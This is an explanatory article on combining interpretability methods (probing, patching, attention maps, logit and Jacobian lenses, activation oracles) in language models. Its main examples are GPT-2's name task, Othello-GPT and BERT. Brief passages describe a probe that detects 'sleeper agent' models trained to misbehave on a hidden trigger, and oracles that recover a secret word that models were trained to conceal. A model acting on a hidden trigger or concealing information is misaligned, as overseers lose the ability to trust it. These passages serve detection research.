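# Combining Methods in Mechanistic Interpretability: Probing, Patching, Attention Analysis and Dimensionality Reduction

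## What is a mechanistic claim, and why does no single method establish one?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Engineers design how a network learns, but training produces the computation itself, in the form of millions or billions of numbers. Researchers examine and alter the values inside the network to work out what that computation is. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) likened this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

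Four methods recur across studies. Researchers train probes, small classifiers that predict some property of the input from the values inside the network. They inspect attention patterns, which record how much each position in a text draws on the others. They use dimensionality reduction to compress many internal values into a few that can be plotted. They also use patching, which replaces an internal value with the one from a different input, and measure how the output changes.

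A language model predicts the next word of a text. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, predicts "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran the model on 100,000 sentences of this form (theirs had "store" instead of "shop") and found that it gave the right name a higher score than the repeated one in 99.3% of them.

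That result does not show how the model got its answer. A model that always produced the first name in the sentence would also answer "Mary" here. That rule gives the wrong answer when the two names at the start are reversed, so well-chosen inputs can eliminate some explanations. But "pick the name that occurs only once" and "pick the name that is not the subject of the last clause" give the same answer as each other in both versions, so this test cannot distinguish them. Even knowing the correct rule would not show which parts of the network carry it out.

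### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which here are the thirteen words and the comma, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and each consists of twelve attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector at one position after the last layer *L* is a plain sum:

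$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector, $a_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ add, and $m_k$ is what the layer's MLP adds. The stream does no processing of its own, which is why Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. An activation is the vector the network computes at a given layer and position for a given input.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position *t*, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one. These weights sum to one and make up the attention pattern. The head then adds to the stream at *t* a weighted mixture of what it read elsewhere:

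$$o_t = W_O W_V \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, x_s$$

The vector $x_s$ is the stream at position *s*, and $A_{t,s}$ is the weight that the head gives it. One pair of learned matrices determines the weights, and a different pair, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determines what the head extracts and what it writes. As Elhage and colleagues stress, where the head reads is therefore separate from what it copies.

The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of values, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back into the stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers often summarise the outcome by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average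 difference of 3.56. On a sentence with exactly that difference, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John" ($e^{3.56}$). The correct name's probability still averaged only 49%, because many other words can follow "to".

The logit difference is also the simplest example of a direction. Each token has a fixed output vector *u*, and if we again ignore rescaling, the difference equals $(u_{Mary} - u_{John}) \cdot h_L$. The vector in brackets is a direction in activation space, and the further the final activation $h_L$ lies along it, the larger the lead of "Mary". Because $h_L$ is a sum, we can split this lead into a contribution from each head and each MLP. But a head that contributes nothing directly can still determine the answer if it writes something that a later head reads.

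A direction need not relate to the output. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a direction as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer and proposed that networks represent meaningful properties this way. They looked beyond single neurons because many respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The proposal has support and known exceptions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a useful approximation. Several directions span a subspace. An attention head usually works in a subspace of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to the same residual stream without interfering with each other.

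### What the claim asserts

The notion of mechanism comes from the philosophy of science, where it means a set of entities and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a mechanistic explanation has to identify the parts, the causal interactions between them and their organisation. In a network the parts interact by passing information along, so the explanation also has to state what that information is. A mechanistic claim about a network therefore specifies which components produce a behaviour, what information they carry and what steps they perform.

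Wang and colleagues make such a claim about the Mary and John sentence. In their account, "duplicate token heads" at the second "John" read from the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. At the final "to", "S-inhibition heads" (S for subject) read that signal and turn the attention of the "name mover heads" away from John. The name mover heads then read the remaining name and copy it to the output. These heads and the connections between them form a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a particular task. Olah and colleagues used the term slightly differently, drawing circuits between directions rather than attention heads.

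A researcher can identify the right components and still be wrong about what they represent or how they affect the output. Even if the S-inhibition heads matter, they might carry a name ("John is the repeated one") or a position ("the repeated name stands fourth"), and either would be enough to turn attention away from John. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, here the vector that a head writes, from its content, which is what the vector stands for. Williams and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. The steps can also be unclear, because a head can increase the logit difference equally by raising the score of "Mary" or lowering the score of "John".

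What should count as a component is also unsettled. The word covers any unit of analysis, such as a head, a neuron, a whole layer or a direction. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note that heads, like neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, and they list finding a better way to divide a network as an open problem. Williams and colleagues doubt that a single correct division exists. Biologists explain the same animal through organs, cells or molecules, depending on their purpose. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a workable position between the two, in which researchers treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it against evidence from neighbouring levels.

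Hu and colleagues also separate what each component does from how those roles are organised. A researcher might establish that some heads copy names and that others suppress John without knowing that the suppression works through the copying heads. In the division used here, that dependence belongs to the steps, and a claim that omits it is incomplete.

Not everyone in the field would accept this definition. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote that researchers still have no shared formal definition of "mechanistic description". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) would restrict the field to causal, falsifiable explanations that refer to real entities in the model. Some researchers go further and require a complete causal path from input to output. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) points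 out that this requirement would exclude most of the field's early work.

### One sentence, four methods

A researcher could use a probe to test whether the activation at the final "to" in the example contains the identity of the repeated name. She would run several thousand sentences of the same form through the model, save the activation at that position from one layer, and train a small classifier to predict whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the activation contains the information in a readable form. This does not show whether later components use the information, which ones do, or in what steps. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and others in which a probe's accuracy did not track the importance of the information for the model's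 behaviour.

Attention patterns require no training, since the model already computes the weights. Here, they show where each head reads from when the model has reached "to". Wang and colleagues found late heads that placed, on average, 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. Some such heads fetch the answer, but the same study also found heads that attend to the names in a similar way and lower the score of whichever name they attend to. The two kinds cannot be distinguished from an attention map, because it displays the weights $A$ and omits the matrices that determine what the head writes. The map shows a route along which information could have travelled, but not what travelled or whether the output depended on it.

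Dimensionality reduction is useful when a researcher does not yet know what to look for. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a collection of activations varies most. On activations from a thousand variants of the sentence, it might produce a plot with two clusters, one for sentences that repeat the first name and one for those that repeat the second. That would suggest a variable worth testing, but it would not show that the model uses it. The largest variation may come from differences in wording, while later layers use a direction along which the activations barely vary. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions, is also useful for exploration. However, Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features it extracts may have no causal role, and like principal component analysis, it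 does not reveal the steps of the model's computation.

In patching, the researcher changes the model's computation. She runs the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the shop, Paul gave a drink to". She then repeats the original run, replacing one head's activation with that head's activation from the other version. If the logit difference collapses, that head matters to the choice between Mary and John. Unlike the other methods, patching tests the first part of the claim directly. But the logit difference would collapse whether the head copied "Mary", detected the second "John" or passed on a signal from an earlier head.

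An intervention's effect can also mislead researchers about how much a component normally contributes. Hu and colleagues draw a parallel with neuroscience, where suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but permanently damaging that region disrupts the song only temporarily. The measured effect depends on how the rest of the system responds. In language models, later components can partly compensate for a removed attention head.

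Each method has different gaps, which is the main reason to combine them. Wang and colleagues used a form of patching to find their heads, attention patterns to see where those heads attend, and a separate test to check that the name movers copy names.

### Separate origins

Nobody designed these methods to work together. Dimensionality reduction came first. Barez and colleagues trace it to 1991, when the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis to follow a small recurrent network's internal state from word to word. Probing developed in natural language processing from about 2015, as researchers asked whether they could recover parts of speech, sentence length or syntactic roles from a layer's activations. Transformers, introduced in 2017, gave the same community attention maps to study, and by 2019 researchers were arguing over whether those maps explained anything.

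The usual tool in computer vision was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a classification. A smaller group of researchers studied what individual neurons respond to by generating images that strongly activate them. Olah and colleagues extended this method, called feature visualisation, to the analysis of circuits, and their work on curve detectors was an early case of combining several kinds of evidence. They gave seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. Among other things, they generated images that activate the neurons, rotated natural images until the neurons stopped firing, worked out the algorithm from the incoming weights, and built a working imitation by setting the weights by hand. They acknowledged that the neurons might also respond to some other, rare stimulus.

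Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which were losing credibility. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who recount this history from the perspective of language-processing research, trace the first use of patching on neural networks to papers published that year by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues. A popular guide to the field later credited it to a 2022 paper, and such misattributions were common. When the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, others had already been probing them and analyzing their attention for years. Many of the newcomers came from AI safety and published on blogs and forums that the older community seldom read. Members of that community complained that the newcomers were reinventing their tools.

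The newcomers had more energy and funding, and many in the older community adopted the name. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe listed four meanings of the name: research into causal mechanisms, any research on a model's internals, the work of one particular community, and interpretability research in general. Readers can therefore learn little from the label alone about the evidence behind a result.

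Barez and colleagues now call an analysis mechanistic only if it examines the model's internals and uses interventions to support causal claims. A probe alone fails the second condition, but it can become part of a mechanistic analysis once researchers intervene on the direction it found. Even then, Barez and colleagues caution that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism that produces it.

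## What does a probe show, and what does it leave open?

In the Mary and John example, a probe on the activation at the final "to" has to tell whether the repeated name came second in the opening clause (label 1, as with "John") or first (label 0). The usual choice is a linear probe in the form of a logistic regression:

$$P(y=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is a vector of the same length (768 numbers in GPT-2 small) and *b* is a single number. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probe gives the correct labels high probability. It doesn't change the language model. The vector *w* is a direction in activation space, and the further an activation lies along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to label 1.

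The researcher also has to choose a layer and a token position. If every sentence has the same wording apart from the names, the starting vector at "to" is always the same, so a probe on it can do no better than chance. Accuracy can rise only after attention heads have brought in information from the names. Researchers therefore often train a separate probe for each layer, and Barez and colleagues recommend reporting how accuracy changes across layers as well as its peak. The choice of sentences matters too, because if "John" were usually the second name when it was repeated, the probe could score well just by recognising John.

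Suppose the probe reaches 95% accuracy on sentences held out of its training. It may have learned to compute the label from other information in the activation, in which case the accuracy partly reflects the probe's own computation. Even if the activation encodes the label directly, later layers may not use it. A low score is also inconclusive, because the model may store the information in a form that a linear probe cannot decode.

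A probe used as an alarm only has to go off at the right time, so it can be useful without the further evidence that a mechanistic claim needs. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in its prompt. The detector's direction was the difference between average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?". It separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, where AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

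### Did the probe do the work?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by itself. Take a probe that labels words as nouns or verbs. For the control task, the researcher flips a coin for each word in the vocabulary and gives every occurrence of that word the same random label. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words one at a time. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

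$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 70% on the random labels has a selectivity of 25 points. If a larger probe scored 96% and 93%, its selectivity would be 3 points, and its extra point of accuracy would provide little information about the model.

Hewitt and Liang found almost exactly this contrast in ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. On a task with 45 parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3%. On random labels, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the hidden-layer probe 92.8%, which gives selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the hidden-layer probe did slightly better on the random version than on the real one. Shrinking the hidden layer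 from 1,000 units to 10 raised that probe's selectivity on parts of speech to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer had slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but those on the second were more selective by 5.4 points. One explanation is that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

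*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because they give a word like "love" one fixed label, whereas in real text it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The control may therefore be much easier than the task it is supposed to calibrate. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how compactly a probe can encode the labels, given the activations. A more complex probe adds to the description length, so the researcher does not have to tune the probe's size by hand.

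The original recipe is also designed for probes that might exploit word identity. The word at the final "to" never varies, so the control there has to target something else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the recipe for probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the study's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A probe that detects only position would do equally well on the shuffled labels. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position cannot account for the whole result.

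### Removing what the probe found

Selectivity says nothing about whether the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting what a probe had found and watching the model's predictions. For a single direction *w*, the deletion is a projection:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Removing one probe's directions is rarely enough, because other directions may carry the same property. So the researchers trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label by more than a point.

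Removing directions from an activation can hurt a model's performance regardless of what those directions encode, so the researchers also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. They worked on BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. Before any removal, BERT predicted words with 94% accuracy when the whole sentence was visible.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
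|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Part of speech is a convincing example of information the model uses, because removing it does far more harm than removing random directions. A probe can also identify phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but removing that information does no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and retain them in later layers.

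Their conclusion that dependency information matters is less well supported. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, whichever directions are removed. When the researchers hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell to 4.67% after both the targeted and the random removal. By the study's own rule, this result is no evidence that BERT uses dependency information. The study also reports almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the importance of a property, but that correlation was calculated from only six properties.

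A null result needs the same caution, because the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route, as Barez and colleagues point out. The deletion may also miss a nonlinear form of the property or remove related properties. Elazar and colleagues checked whether they had removed related properties by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its output step. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for fine-grained parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependencies, so deleting dependencies had removed more than they intended.

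### Othello-GPT

The best-known dispute over a probe concerns a model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3", and training included neither the rules nor a picture of the board. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A model trained without the quarter of all possible games that open on C5 still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

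To test whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with error rates that never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error rate to 1.7%. Hewitt and Liang had warned about this sort of probe, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises the worry that the probe, rather than the model, computed the board. But hidden-layer probes had an error rate of about 25% on the untrained network, which is some evidence against this because it shows that they could not work out the board from just any encoding of the moves.

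The stronger evidence came from an intervention. The researchers picked one disc, say a white one on E6, and adjusted the model's activations in small steps until the probe reported it as black:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here *B′* is the edited board and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's reading *p*(*x*) is from it. They made the change at the latest move, from a chosen layer up to the last, because later layers would otherwise restore some of the original board. They compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed as errors. The average number of errors was 2.72 without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

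Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. In their tests, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels, against about 75% with the colour labels.

The difference arises because the players alternate turns. "Mine" means black when Black is to move and white one move later. A direction for "mine" therefore corresponds to black in half the positions and white in the other half, and a linear probe for colour cannot undo the switch. A probe with a hidden layer can, by combining the direction with whose turn it is. So the suspicion about the first probes was probably right to a small extent. The model did represent the board, but the conversion into colours seems to have happened in the probes.

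The new labels also made the intervention simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02. Researchers can also trace a linear code back to the components that write it. Heads in the first layer pass on which squares players have used, and their output points almost directly away from the "empty" direction. Other heads attend to only one player's moves.

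Nanda and colleagues also found a limit to this account. If the model first works out the board and then derives the legal moves, the board should become readable in an earlier layer than the moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves often became readable first, even when the probe was not required to read all 64 squares correctly. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the board in these late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors. The researchers concluded that the model probably has several circuits for the task.

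Many later works have kept the broad interpretation that the model contains a "world model". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a compelling example of an internal model of an external state. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, which they call considerably stronger evidence. Testing several models makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one network, but recovering the layout does not show that the models use it. The editing experiments remain better evidence of use.

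The experiments support the claim that OthelloGPT represents the board and that this representation affects its moves, perhaps alongside shortcuts that bypass it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as a two-step procedure in which the model updates the board and then predicts legal moves, but this summary is too simple for the endgame.

### Readouts that produce words

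To find out when the legal moves became readable, Nanda and colleagues did not train a second probe. They used the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the output vectors that normally turn the last layer's activation into a score for each token, and applies them to an earlier layer:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

The rows of $W_U$ are the output vectors *u* from the Mary and John example. At a late layer, the lens might already rank "Mary" first at the final "to". The researcher needs no labels or training and doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for. But she has to assume that earlier layers write information in the same format as the last one, which is roughly true near the end of a model but often false in earlier layers. A later version, the tuned lens, adds a correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final output.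 Barez and colleagues note that this can hide intermediate steps, because the lens learns to output the final answer directly.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It makes the correction from the model's own sensitivities:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

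The derivative describes how a small change to the activation at position *t* would change the final activation at *t* or at a later position *t′*. The researchers averaged this derivative over positions and over a thousand texts. The resulting matrix, $J_\ell$, translates an activation into the words it would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, across typical contexts. If $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

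In one test, the researchers told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to silently work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the copying, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when the researchers swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across many such categories, the swap moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some link between the directions and the model's answers is built in, since they derived the directions from their effects on output.

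The lens assumes that a linear approximation averaged over many contexts is good enough for the particular case. It can only display concepts that have a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the model. A word's absence from the lens is also weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. When Gurnee and colleagues had the model continue a passage that called for an adjective, the model supplied one, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens. The word appeared only when they asked the model to name the part of speech. A probe trained on part-of-speech labels tests for the kind of information that the lens missed.

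Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of a language model to accept activations as part of its prompt and answer questions about them in full sentences. The prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". After the copy's second layer, the researchers scale each activation to the length of the residual stream vector at its placeholder, then add it to that vector. They trained the copy on about a million examples, which included yes/no classification, questions about hidden instructions, and predicting the text before or after an activation. On models trained to hide a secret word, where the right answer is known, the copy named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

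A researcher can ask an oracle a new question without collecting labels for it, but she has to assume that what the oracle learned from its training questions carries over to the new one. An oracle is also far more powerful than the hidden-layer probes that did so well on random labels. It might reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer by reading that, a shortcut called text inversion. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people. They then gave the oracles activations from prompts containing only a name and asked about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, against 5% for an untrained version, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Text inversion alone cannot explain that gain, because the facts were not in the prompt, but the accuracy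 is low. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text inversion among the reasons that oracles are hard to evaluate.

Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their oracles often make wrong guesses and answer even when their confidence is low. An oracle's answer is also only a sentence, so it gives researchers nothing to intervene on comparable to the direction from a linear probe, which they can delete, as in BERT, or add, as in Othello-GPT.

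## What do attention patterns and low-dimensional pictures show?

At the final "to" of the Mary and John sentence, an attention head can read from any of fourteen positions. How it divides its attention depends on a comparison of vectors. The head multiplies the residual stream at "to" by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the stream at every position by another matrix, $W_K$, to get a key. The better a key matches the query, the higher that position scores:

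$$S_{t,s} = \frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_s)}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{t,s} = \frac{e^{S_{t,s}}}{\sum_{r\le t} e^{S_{t,r}}}$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in the query vector, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights.

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose "Mary" scores 3, the earlier "John" scores 1 and every other position is negligible. The head then gives Mary 88% of its attention. Raising Mary's score to 4 increases this to 95%, but so does lowering John's to 0. The attention map is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether a head attends to Mary because Mary's score is higher or, as in Wang and colleagues' account, because John's is lower.

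Since the query and key matrices affect the output only through their product, Elhage and colleagues combine them into one matrix, and do the same for the two matrices that determine what the head writes:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

A head's QK matrix determines which positions it attends to, and its OV matrix determines what it writes to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, each is a 768×768 matrix of rank at most 64, so each uses only a small part of the residual stream. Because an attention map omits the OV matrix, it can show a large weight on position *s* even when $W_{OV}x_s$ is close to zero and the head moves almost nothing from that position. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposed improvements to attention maps, including one that corrects for this by accounting for the size of the vectors that the weights multiply.

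### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about what attention weights explain before they knew much about transformer attention heads. The debate was mostly about recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running state. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these states, and the network used the average to classify the text. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heatmap over the words and treated the highlighted words as the reasons for the prediction.

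In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether different weights lead to different predictions. Both should hold if attention weights explain a model's predictions.

Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, and with the effect of deleting the word. On film reviews, the rank correlation averaged about 0.44 with gradients and 0.34 with deletion, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation. They then kept a trained network fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the network's attention fell on "waste". Moving it to "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01.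 They found cases like this in all their datasets. The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital discharge notes. For patients labelled as diabetic, changing the weights did change the prediction, perhaps because a few words revealed the diagnosis.

"Was" could stand in for "waste" probably because these networks process text in both directions and carry information from word to word, so the state at one word already reflects others. In support of this explanation, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.67 in a simpler network that processed each word separately.

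Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that computes them. A trained model might never produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation for a prediction does not make the first one false.

Some of the original tasks were poor tests. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced a network to weight all words equally, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. Attention hardly mattered there, so it is unsurprising that changing the weights had little effect. On the diabetes task, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the networks from eight random starting points (seeds). For patients without diabetes, attention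 differed so much between seeds that the alternative weights no longer looked unusual.

They then trained complete models to match the original model's predictions while using different attention patterns. On film reviews, one such model scored 0.905 and the original scored 0.902, although their attention differed by 0.615 out of a maximum of about 0.69. So a trained model can compute very different attention and still make nearly the same predictions.

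But the original weights picked out useful words better than the adversarial model's weights did. Wiegreffe and Pinter used each set to weight the words in a simpler network that processed every word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial model's weights.

That result shows that the weights contain information about the task, but not that the original network's predictions depended on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which match what the model computed. They defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations and advise caution to anyone who wants a single faithful one. A mechanistic claim needs faithfulness, so the two papers disagree less on this point than their titles suggest.

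The low correlations are weaker evidence than the swapped weights. *Order in the Court* found that measures of importance often disagree with each other too, particularly on a transformer, so their disagreement with attention proves little. Jain and Wallace found that gradients and deletion agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention, but they warned against treating those measures as ground truth.

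In another 2019 study, Serrano and Smith deleted words in order of supposed importance and counted how many deletions it took to change the model's decision. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), rankings that combined each attention weight with its gradient predicted importance better than the weights alone. This makes sense because the gradient adds information about how the output depends on the attention layer's input.

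### Why a head attends where it does

In a transformer, each position accumulates information from others over many layers, so the word at a position may not explain why a head attends to it. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had read the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written information about Zambia to the position of that "a".

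When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. They suspected that the head attends to places that do not belong together, so they wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed all were in one country, when one was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. This happened because a country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and had almost no similarity to those of foreign cities (0.01). Countries and their own cities had positive similarity in the residual stream, so the head's matrices had reversed the sign.

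The pattern was still hard to find in ordinary text. Some strongly attended examples did not involve places. When Luger and colleagues tried the other 51 African countries in the Zambia passage, the median weight was only 0.27. They conclude that they explained part of what the head does.

They found the hidden Zambian information with QK attribution, a method that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had developed. It starts by writing the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, which here are directions that a sparse autoencoder has learned. An attention score is linear in each of the two vectors it compares, so the score splits into a contribution from every pair of features:

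$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_t)\, f_j(x_s)\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{remainder}$$

The number $f_i$ is how active feature *i* is, and $v_i$ is its direction. The remainder contains a constant and whatever the features don't capture. Sorting the pairs by the size of their contribution shows which information at the reading position matched which information at the source. In the Zambia passage, the largest contribution came from the pair formed by an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a".

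Kamath and colleagues used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?". They found two groups of heads that attended from the colour word to "banana", one when the colour fitted and the other when it did not. Each group wrote a different signal for later layers. So the comparison took place in the QK matrices, and the answer was encoded in which heads attended. An attention map from one head would show that it attended to "banana", but not that this depended on whether the colour fitted. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

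The researchers then tested this by strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the query input to these heads. Attention shifted from the first group of heads to the second, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads behaved similarly when the model checked sums such as 18+5=23.

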